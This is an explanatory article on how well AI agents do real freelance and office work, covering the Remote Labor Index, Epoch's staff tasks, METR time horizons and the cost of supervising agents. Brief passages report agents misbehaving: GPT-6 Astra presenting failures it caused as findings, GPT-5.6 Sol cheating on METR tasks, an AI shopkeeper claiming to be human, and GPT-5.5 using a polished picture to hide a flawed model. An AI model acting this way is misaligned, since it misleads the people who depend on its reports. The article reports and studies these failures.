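Each project has a brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. One client wanted five short 3D animations to advertise earbuds, with a separate clip for features such as the replaceable battery in the stem. Another wanted a browser game in which falling objects merge into bigger ones, with music, sound effects and controls that work on a phone. The agent gets the brief and the files, and is instructed not to ask questions.

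Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture are among the largest categories in the index. Earlier tests of agents consisted mostly of programming, research and writing, which language models do best, so the scores are low partly because the index covers other work.

The researchers also excluded jobs that need a physical presence, a team or conversations with the client, and jobs such as search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. They left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. That last choice makes the index harder than the freelance market as a whole, but leaving out conversations with clients probably makes it easier, because agents have coped badly when information arrives in pieces. The automation rate therefore doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that AI can do, and it's unclear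 whether that share is higher or lower.

### How the judges decide

A trained judge reads the brief, opens the professional's work and the agent's work side by side, and gives the agent one of three grades. Grade 1 means a reasonable client would not accept the work. Grade 2 means the client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version did. Grade 3 means it is better than the professional's. Three judges grade each project, the majority decides, and

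automation rate = projects with grade 2 or 3 ÷ all projects.

Manus's 2.5% therefore stands for six projects out of 240.

The judges try not to hold the agent to a higher standard than the professional, so they don't penalize it for a small flaw or minor omission that the professional's own files also had. They can spend up to 20 minutes on each project but took 11.4 on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

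Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliable grading. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers had a better safeguard, which was to recheck every piece of work that the judges had passed. Two of them also regraded one AI deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that the judges had wrongly rejected. By their own calculation, a check of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than double Manus's score, though nothing suggests the true rate is close to that.

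The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the agents, because the researchers kept only projects in which the professional had succeeded. This left out freelancers who missed the deadline, misread the brief or had their work sent back. Professionals newly hired for the 240 jobs, and not allowed to ask questions, would surely fail some of them.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added results for three newer models. The table gives the main scores so far, and the number of accepted projects is calculated from the percentages.

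| Published | Model or agent | Scaffold | Projects accepted | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands | 2 | 0.8% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenHands | 4 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | Its own | 6 | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Codex, with a critic agent | 15 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, with a critic agent | 20 | 8.3% |
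| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code, with a critic agent | 38 | 15.8% |

The 4.17% is probably the source of the "less than 4.5%" that Marcus quoted in April 2026. Even the first score was published some time after the work it measured, since Manus had done most of its projects in June 2025.

The early scores depend on so few projects that the models' ranking means little. Manus beat Grok 4 by one project. Scale AI publishes no confidence intervals, but if the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval would be about 1% to 5% for Manus, 5% to 13% for Opus 4.8 and 12% to 21% for Fable 5. Luck can't explain the rise since 2025 and is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

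Because agents fail almost every project, judges also compared two AI versions of the same project to detect progress. These comparisons produce an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Professionals are set at 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, so Mazeika and colleagues described progress as steady even though the automation rate was still close to zero. Judges found these comparisons harder and agreed on 56.9% of them, against 33% by chance.

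Scale AI says on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page that only its 230 private projects count towards the official scores. The other ten are public, and a model might have trained on them. But the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240, so the public ten probably count too.

Early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score, such as the 16.1% in Clark's (2026) newsletter of 6 July, *Import AI 464*. That score covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before judges had graded the rest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 had passed 35 of the 218. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 35 out of 240, or 14.6%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of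 difficulty, so there was no reason to expect a very different result from them. The Center for AI Safety's current figure of 15.8% is 38 out of 240, which would mean that Fable 5 passed three of the last 22.

Nobody appears to have published a newer leading score. The later models Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have none. In November 2026, Epoch AI's page on the index, which takes its results from the official leaderboards, still described scores as in the low single digits.

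### A day instead of an hour, and a critic

The models changed between October 2025 and July 2026, but so did almost everything around them.

In 2025 the researchers capped spending at $30 per project, but the agents used $2.34 on average. Some agents could use a screen and mouse through software that Scale AI had built, in sessions that ended after an hour by default. This access didn't always help, as GPT-5 passed two projects with it and four with only a command line.

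By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and GIMP for images. Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, each with an added tool for viewing the screen and clicking. The budget rose to $50 per project for most models and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word read or written.

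The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to rate their own work too highly. When the first agent finishes, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work strictly against the brief. The first agent then revises, and the cycle repeats until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. No person is involved, so the result still counts as autonomous work.

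The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improves results, but it has published no scores without the critic and none for a 2025 model in the new set-up. The jump from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better models, better software, more time and more money, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Some of the gain must come from the models, because Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same scaffold, time limit and kind of critic. Fable 5 also had three times the budget, but that partly reflects its higher price, so it did not get three times as much thinking.

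The change of set-up weakens the figures each side cites most. The 2.5% probably understates what the agents of 2025 could have done with a day to work and a critic reviewing the results. The sixfold rise in about eight months overstates how much the models alone improved. Whether the gains came from the model or the software around it hardly matters to an employer deciding whether to use an agent now, since both are available.

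The cost does matter. Mazeika and colleagues proposed a measure called autoflation, the fall in the total price of all the projects if clients always chose the cheaper acceptable version:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheaper acceptable price for each project ÷ sum of the professionals' prices).

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 from professionals, and an agent can do only the first one acceptably, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. If the agent's work on the first project costs $120 instead, autoflation is zero, even though the automation rate is still one in three.

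In 2025 agents cost almost nothing, but the projects they could do were cheap. The projects Manus completed successfully were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, which was half its share of projects by number. An agent with a budget of up to $150 can cost nearly as much as the median freelancer's fee of $200. It would still save money on the larger projects if it could do them.

### What rejected work looks like

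In the original study, judges marked 45.6% of AI deliverables as poor quality, 35.7% as incomplete, 17.6% as corrupted or in an unusable format and 14.8% as inconsistent. A deliverable could have several of these faults. One agent sent an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound effects and audio mixing, logos and advertisements, report writing, and charts for the web. Manus made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for a food company's Facebook page.

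The failures of July 2026 are less crude. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but its prongs were crude and rounded where a jeweller would have shaped them. The newer models' one-minute animated advertisements for a tree-care company moved more smoothly than earlier ones and matched the voiceover better. Fable 5's ring, advertisement and bathroom plans all still fell short of what a client would accept.

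The bathroom project needed a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model had the wrong shapes and no surface textures, so the picture did not show the room it had designed. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the problem. This is the same kind of fault as the invented spreadsheet figures that Wang and colleagues found.

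### Why an AI judge was too generous

Paying people to grade 240 projects for every new model is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an agent that opens both versions in real programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. It adjusted a single strictness threshold until the agent passed about 3% of the work from four older systems (Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6), close to the 3.3% that people had passed. It then tested the agent on two models it had not used to set the threshold.

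| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four earlier models together | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The AI judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 15. It ranked the models almost correctly, so it could still be useful for telling which of two models is better. But its percentages were misleading, since it gave GPT-5.5 a higher acceptance rate than human judges later gave Fable 5.

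The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the room from several sides, and agents are still weak at using such programs. The threshold also matched only the total number of passes on work that was mostly bad. It didn't show that the AI judge could tell good work from work that merely looked good, which newer models produce more of.

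The critic may have made things worse. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had revised their work until one AI agent approved it, which makes another AI agent more likely to approve it too. This is only a guess, and testing it would mean running the judge on work made without a critic.

Other tests of agents, such as TheAgentCompany, also use a language model for some of the grading. The error there should be smaller, because checking whether a message mentions a deadline is much easier than judging a ring. OpenAI found that on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. But the Remote Labor Index result shows that a grader can be accurate on one generation of models and badly wrong on the next.

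### Long jobs were no harder than short ones

In programming, agents do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR uses this pattern to measure AI by task length. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern by grouping the projects by how long the professionals had worked on them. Success stayed flat or increased slightly as the hours rose.

The projects vary so much that the hours they took freelancers are a poor measure of how hard they are for agents. A musician can write out a recorded tune fairly quickly, and a person can notice that a game is dull by playing it, but agents still fail at both. An illustration or a program may take a professional a whole day and an agent a few minutes. Within one field, such as video, longer jobs could still be harder for agents, and grouping all 23 fields together could hide the pattern. Freelancers also reported the hours themselves,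 and the figures are missing for 16% of the projects.

A manager therefore can't find suitable work for an agent by choosing small jobs, because an agent may fail a freelancer's two-hour task but complete someone else's 30-hour one.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests standalone commissions, but most employees do work that depends on their employer's habits and earlier projects. Epoch AI tried to test this kind of work in February 2026, when Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, gave the best agents of the time some of his regular tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the experiment. The agents failed every task, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. He thought researchers should run more tests like this because benchmarks all seemed to be running into the same limits.

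Epoch then turned the idea into a regular test called the Epoch Automation Reports. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) published the results of six models on five categories of task in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects, running pilot experiments, writing code and analysing data. Epoch marked the models' work against a rubric listing what it expects from an employee who does the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

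Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failing mark. If a member of staff had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes.

The agents did better on clearly defined work such as coding, and worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models under study could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers, which its own mistake had caused, as an important finding about those models. This is the most serious failure in the report, because a reader who did not check the settings would have believed the finding.

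Another failure, on a graphic design task, was less dangerous. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

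Epoch is one small research organisation, and its tasks are weak evidence about accountancy or nursing. But the test has an advantage over larger benchmarks because the people who set the standard are the ones who would have to use the work. The test may also be harsh, since managers send back employees' first drafts too, and a new employee might not satisfy every item on the rubric at the first attempt.

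### Record scores and work nobody would accept

The models that failed Epoch's staff tasks were also the top scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 and Fable 5.1 came second with 164. Those two also tied for first on the staff tasks, with 65%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra later led the index, and they failed the staff tasks too.

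The same contrast appeared a year earlier. In September 2025 OpenAI published results on GDPval showing that performance had more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). A month later GPT-5 passed four of the 240 freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues accept that models were already close to people on the kinds of task in GDPval, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The freelance projects take professionals more than twice as long on average and usually end in a video, a drawing or a 3D model. The two results are compatible because GDPval covers the tasks GPT-5 was best at.

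Hong and colleagues give more general reasons for the gap. Benchmark makers tend to choose tasks that separate new models from old ones, so a record score means only that a model beat its predecessors. They also prefer tasks whose answers are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the tests.

An agent can also fail most commissions because meeting every requirement is much less likely than meeting most of them. Suppose a commission has 20 requirements, the client rejects work that misses any of them, and the agent's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. An agent that meets each requirement 65% of the time would produce acceptable work about once in 5,500 attempts. If it met each requirement 90% of the time, it would succeed on 12% of attempts, rising to 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%.

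Real requirements are not independent, and clients forgive small faults, so the true curve is gentler, but it has the same general shape. An agent could go from 65% to 90% on a checklist and still fail nearly nine commissions in ten. The next few points would then greatly increase the share of commissions it completed successfully. This helps reconcile the low automation rates of 2025 with the steady improvement in Elo scores at the time, and it is a reason not to read 65% on Epoch's rubric as two thirds of the way to automation.

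As long as the work falls short, somebody has to find and fix the faults. That may take less time than doing the job from scratch, or more, as METR's first developer trial suggests. Hong and colleagues think this need for checking and repair explains why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores, and they expect the effects to grow as more tasks no longer need checking.

Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work and has removed the task from its test. This makes sense, since a task that models pass no longer separates them, but it makes the average harder to interpret. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI can't yet do, and the average could stay near 65% for years while agents take over more of the work.

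## How quickly this evidence goes out of date

Epoch AI can drop a task from its staff test once models master it, but most of the studies that critics cite describe a single round of runs, so their numbers stay the same while the models change. The table below gives the dates of those runs. "Strongest" here means the model with the longest time horizon in METR's measurements, which the next part explains. In December 2026 the strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of these studies tested either.

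| Study | Model behind the best-known figure | When the runs took place | Published | Months from runs to publication | Strongest public model at publication | Age of the runs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Late 2024 | December 2024 | Up to 2 | o1 | 24 months |
| CRMArena-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, preview version | March to May 2025 | May 2025 | Up to 2 | o3 | At least 19 months |
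| Anthropic's first shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | March and April 2025 | June 2025 | 2 | o3 | 20 months |
| METR's first developer trial | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Mostly February and March 2025 | July 2025 | 4 | o3, or Grok 4, new that month | 21 months |
| Remote Labor Index | Manus | Mostly June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 | GPT-5 | 18 months |
| METR's repeat of the trial | Various late-2025 tools | August to late 2025 | February 2026 | About 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 months |

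Of the six studies, only the Remote Labor Index tested the strongest model available when it was published, and GPT-5 did worse on it than Manus.

The researchers caused little of the delay. The shop ran for five weeks, METR's developers did most of their tasks in two months, and no team took more than about four months to write up its results. Peer review adds less delay than one might expect, because researchers usually post their papers online first. It made one paper more current, because Xu and colleagues added Gemini 2.5 Pro to TheAgentCompany before the conference version came out. But a reader who goes by the 2026 date on CRMArena-Pro's journal version will mistake its early-2025 scores for new ones.

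The press was usually quick too. Most of the lag comes from people who keep citing a result. In December 2026, someone who quotes the 19% slowdown is describing tools from 21 months earlier. METR took about four of those months to write up the result, and the other 17 came after publication.

### How METR measures the pace

A study's age matters only if models have improved much since it was done. The best-known measure of this improvement is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a given chance of finishing.

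METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

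P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

P is the agent's chance of finishing a task that takes people time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half, and β sets how steeply P falls as t increases. In August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running thread on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 66% chance on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

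Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. The horizon also doesn't show how much agents speed up human workers. METR (2026) noted in January that estimating this would require knowing how long people spend on prompting, waiting and checking.

In March 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran Anthropic's first shop, at about 50 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

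The two figures are roughly consistent. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours is a 48-fold rise, or between five and six doublings, in about a year and a half. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, the horizon would have reached only about five hours. At the newer pace, a study that takes four months to write up is one doubling behind when it appears, and the tools in METR's first developer trial are now nearly six doublings behind.

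### How far to trust the horizons

Any single time-horizon estimate is uncertain, especially a recent one. METR's older set of 228 tasks included only five that take people 16 hours or more, and since May 2026 METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

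Cheating makes measurement even harder. *METR Benchmarking*, an online explainer, reports that when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR declined to endorse any of the three figures. The new tasks are longer, but Faisal notes that the times humans need for them are mostly estimates.

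The estimated rate of improvement is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for an AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. That weakens comparisons with models from before 2025, but it affects the comparison made here less because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range.

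The more serious objection is that the trend may not hold for other kinds of work. *How to game the METR plot* argues that it is unlikely to, because many of the longer tasks were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises of the sort AI companies train their models on. METR also describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. The horizons are therefore good evidence that a 2025 score on a well-defined task is out of date, but weaker evidence that results from freelance design work or running a café are out of date too.

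### Forecasts scored against results

Another way to measure the pace is to check past forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised within six months took between six and 18 months.

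Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. They reached 94% that September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Marcus had called a forecast of such progress by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, "pure fantasy".

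Todd's scoring leans on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and progress has been fastest. One of its measures is METR's horizon, so the two aren't fully independent. Todd was too optimistic about AI companies' revenue, but he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI found that forecasts made one year ahead, for 2025, had mostly been close. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. Forecasts for 2026 that relied on a slower long-run trend were less accurate.

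Todd admits he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, a mistake that also affects how people read the freelance results. The leading score on the Remote Labor Index rose by two thirds, from 2.5% to 4.17%, though this looked like stagnation. It then reached 15.8% in July 2026.

### Old numbers in new articles

On 2 April 2026, the summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gave the March 2025 doubling time of seven months as current. It also put the time horizon at about two hours for o3, released in April 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That sixfold rise in ten months is a doubling about every four months, so the title does not match the page's own figures.

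Vending Times made a similar mistake when it called Anthropic's ten-month-old shop experiment recent. Careful organisations also fall behind. In November 2026, Epoch AI's page on the Remote Labor Index was still out of date, four months after the leading score reached 15.8%.

Marcus's "less than 4.5%" was probably an accurate report of the best score when he published it in April 2026, but it was out of date by July.

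### Findings that may last longer

A completion rate describes a particular model, so it goes out of date as quickly as that model does. Some of the same studies also produced findings about people or about methods of measurement. There is less reason to expect a new model to make those findings out of date, but researchers still have to check whether they hold.

One such finding is that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. METR measured this in its first trial, but its later survey gives only indirect evidence, and nobody has published a comparison of estimated and measured time savings for the models of late 2026. The tendency probably persists, as METR expected, but its current size is unknown. It could also shrink while the actual speedup grows, in which case people would be right that AI helps and wrong only about how much.

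There is better evidence that automatic marking overrates agents' work. METR found this in 2025 with code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the Center for AI Safety found it in July 2026 with its AI judge of freelance work. According to the April 2026 summary, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. METR also says on its time horizons page that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

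These results cover several generations of models and different kinds of work, and the error is in the same direction each time. The size of the error varies a lot, so subtracting a fixed amount from a new score won't correct it.

Even a repeated finding may go out of date. Chen and colleagues found that the leading models of 2026 still had the weakness in long conversations, but they also removed most of it from small models through training.

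### Why every new test looks like the last one

Critics can fairly reply that the conclusion still holds even though the numbers change. The best score was 24.0% on TheAgentCompany in December 2024, 24.0% on APEX-Agents in January 2026, 25.5% on Sierra's banking test that March and 21.2% on WorkplaceAgents in November.

METR's November update gives the critics more support. It included tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR, but its staff considered none of the tests useful.

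Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the critics' case with data OpenAI and Google have published about their models' performance on work their own employees give them. Faisal reports that, by Naam's figures, the models can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with an 80% success rate. Projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle in-house grew much more slowly between June and October than such projections predicted. If so, failures on messy everyday work go out of date more slowly than failures on benchmarks.

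Naam compares real work with projections from a general index of AI ability, and he acknowledges objections that the index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic, which publishes less, may be well ahead. But the gap doesn't depend entirely on projections, because METR's measured 80% horizon had already passed three hours in April, far above 16 minutes.

Critics can also point to broken promises, such as Altman's suggestion that agents might join the workforce in 2025. By Todd's rule of thumb, "six months" means six to 18, so company leaders' promises are often fulfilled up to a year late. An employer who dismisses staff because of such a promise may struggle for a year before it comes true.

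The run of scores near 24% does not show a lack of progress, because people who build tests choose tasks that the current models mostly fail. When models catch up, the builders drop those tasks, as Epoch AI did with its basic charts, or add much longer ones, as METR did in November. In April 2026, Lee was already warning in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. Someone who reads only about the newest tests will therefore see agents failing every year, however much they improve.

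Comparing scores on the same tasks over time avoids this problem. On WorkBench, the best agent went from 43% in March 2024 to 89% in June 2026. On APEX-Agents, the leading score rose from 24% to 82% in less than a year, though the test was revised in between. Results improved even on judgment tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A low score on a new test is good evidence of what agents can't do in the month it appears, but weak evidence of what they won't be able to do over the following year.

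### What a citation should include

Anyone who quotes one of these figures should name the model and the date of the runs, since the article may have been published a year or more later. They should also describe the scaffold and any limits on time or money, because the Remote Labor Index agents of 2025 often had an hour to use a computer, while those of 2026 had up to a day and a critic. Finally, they should say whether anyone has rerun the test, and with what result.

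In TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 simulated office tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 24% on its own in late 2024, using the OpenHands scaffold. GPT-5 finished 40% of a slightly adapted set in 2025, and nobody has published a score for a 2026 model. In METR's early-2025 trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. A repeat with late-2025 tools suggested a speedup, but METR did not trust the estimate of its size because too many developers refused to work without AI.

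## What the studies show about working without supervision

None of the studies that critics cite left an agent in charge of real work with nobody watching. People approved the AI shopkeepers' large purchases, and the Remote Labor Index used commissions that a professional had already completed, so no client was waiting for the agent's version. Conclusions about unsupervised work therefore have to combine partial evidence from several studies.

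### The cases side by side

| Study | Who was in charge | Setting | Other people involved | Human comparison | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Agent alone | Simulated | Patient simulated colleagues | None | 175 tasks |
| CRMArena-Pro | Agent alone | Invented records in real software | Simulated customers, some asking for confidential data | None | 4,280 requests |
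| METR's two developer trials | Developer, with AI as an assistant | Real | Not part of the test | The same developers without AI | 246 tasks, then over 800 |
| Anthropic's first shop | Agent, with people checking emails and large purchases | Real | Staff, some trying to trick it | None | One shop, five weeks |
| Newsroom shop | Agent, with a person approving some purchases | Real | Journalists trying to trick it | None | Two versions, three weeks |
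| Street shop and café | Agent, with paid staff and Andon Labs' oversight | Real | Ordinary customers and employees | None | One of each |
| Remote Labor Index | Agent alone | Real past commissions | None, and no questions allowed | A professional's accepted work | 240 projects |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Agent alone | Real | None | Epoch's standard for employees | Five kinds of task |

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a full test of autonomy, but its automation rate doesn't show whether an agent would succeed at the same project twice.

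| Study | Strongest conclusion it supports | What people wrongly use it for |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Early-2025 agents could not do most office tasks alone, even with clear instructions | The failure rate of current agents |
| CRMArena-Pro | Generic early-2025 agents did much worse when they had to ask for information | The failure rate of a customer-service agent that a company has built for the job |
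| METR's developer trials | Skilled people overestimated how much early-2025 tools helped them | Proof that AI slows programmers down, or that agents can't work alone |
| Anthropic's first shop | A leading model could sell below cost for weeks and claim to be human for a day and a half | How often agents break down |
| Newsroom shop | A persistent person could talk an agent and its AI boss into giving everything away | How ordinary customers would treat it |
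| Street shop and café | An agent can set up a business but needs people to cover for its daily mistakes | Proof that a human manager would have made a profit |
| Remote Labor Index | Agents still failed most commissions in July 2026 | The share of remote jobs that AI can do |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Top benchmark scores didn't mean work that an employer would accept | Evidence about other professions |

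Even the developer trial, the most carefully controlled of these studies, can't show which tasks AI helped with. Developers did each task once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed METR's public data and calculated that AI could have saved time on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The overall slowdown was 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method.

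### When handing over a task saves time

Suppose a person needs T minutes to do a task. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task from the beginning. The expected time is

c + (1 − p)T

which is less than T whenever c is less than pT. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 30.3% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany. For a one-hour task, the break-even point at that success rate is 0.303 × 60, or about 18 minutes. Someone who can brief the agent and check its work in 10 minutes should expect to spend about 52 minutes and save eight. So an agent that fails 70% of the time can still be worth using, if its failures are quick to spot.

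*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's paper on its test of professional tasks, uses similar arithmetic and finds that the benefit of using a model shrinks once people have to review and redo its work. Lijo compares the speedups with and without review. OpenAI said in its announcement that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but the paper's figure was 1.12 to 1.39 times when an expert reviewed GPT-5's output and redid what failed. Review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 never failed.

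The paper also considers running the model again after a failure instead of doing the task by hand. The expected time is then c ÷ p, which is 33 minutes in the example above. This formula holds only if every attempt has a 30% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. If the agent always fails the same tasks, its owner could keep checking failed attempts at those tasks indefinitely.

Both calculations assume that the person catches every failure. Suppose instead that the checker misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure takes 120 minutes to sort out before anyone can redo the task. About 7% of all tasks now end in a missed failure, which adds 8.4 minutes to the average and wipes out the saving. (If the 120 minutes include redoing the task, the average is 56 minutes and a small saving remains.)

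If nobody checks the agent's work, every failure goes unnoticed. Suppose giving the agent its instructions takes two of the 10 minutes. The average time per task is then 2 + 0.697 × 180, or about 127 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the task by hand. An agent with a 30.3% success rate can therefore be worth using under close supervision but not without any.

The table applies the same assumptions to better agents and costlier mistakes. By hand, the task takes 60 minutes.

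| Agent's success rate | Cost of a missed failure, on top of redoing the task | Average with checking | Average without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.3% | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 127 minutes |
| 30.3% | 600 minutes | 94 minutes | 462 minutes |
| 90% | 120 minutes | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 600 minutes | 22 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 98% | 120 minutes | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 98% | 600 minutes | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |

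At a 90% completion rate, the agent saves a lot of time under supervision whether its mistakes are fairly minor or serious. Without supervision, it saves 40 minutes per task if mistakes are fairly minor and wastes eight minutes if they are serious. At 98%, checking its work wastes time if mistakes are fairly minor but is still worthwhile if they are serious. Whether an agent is ready for unsupervised work therefore depends on how serious its mistakes are as well as on its completion rate.

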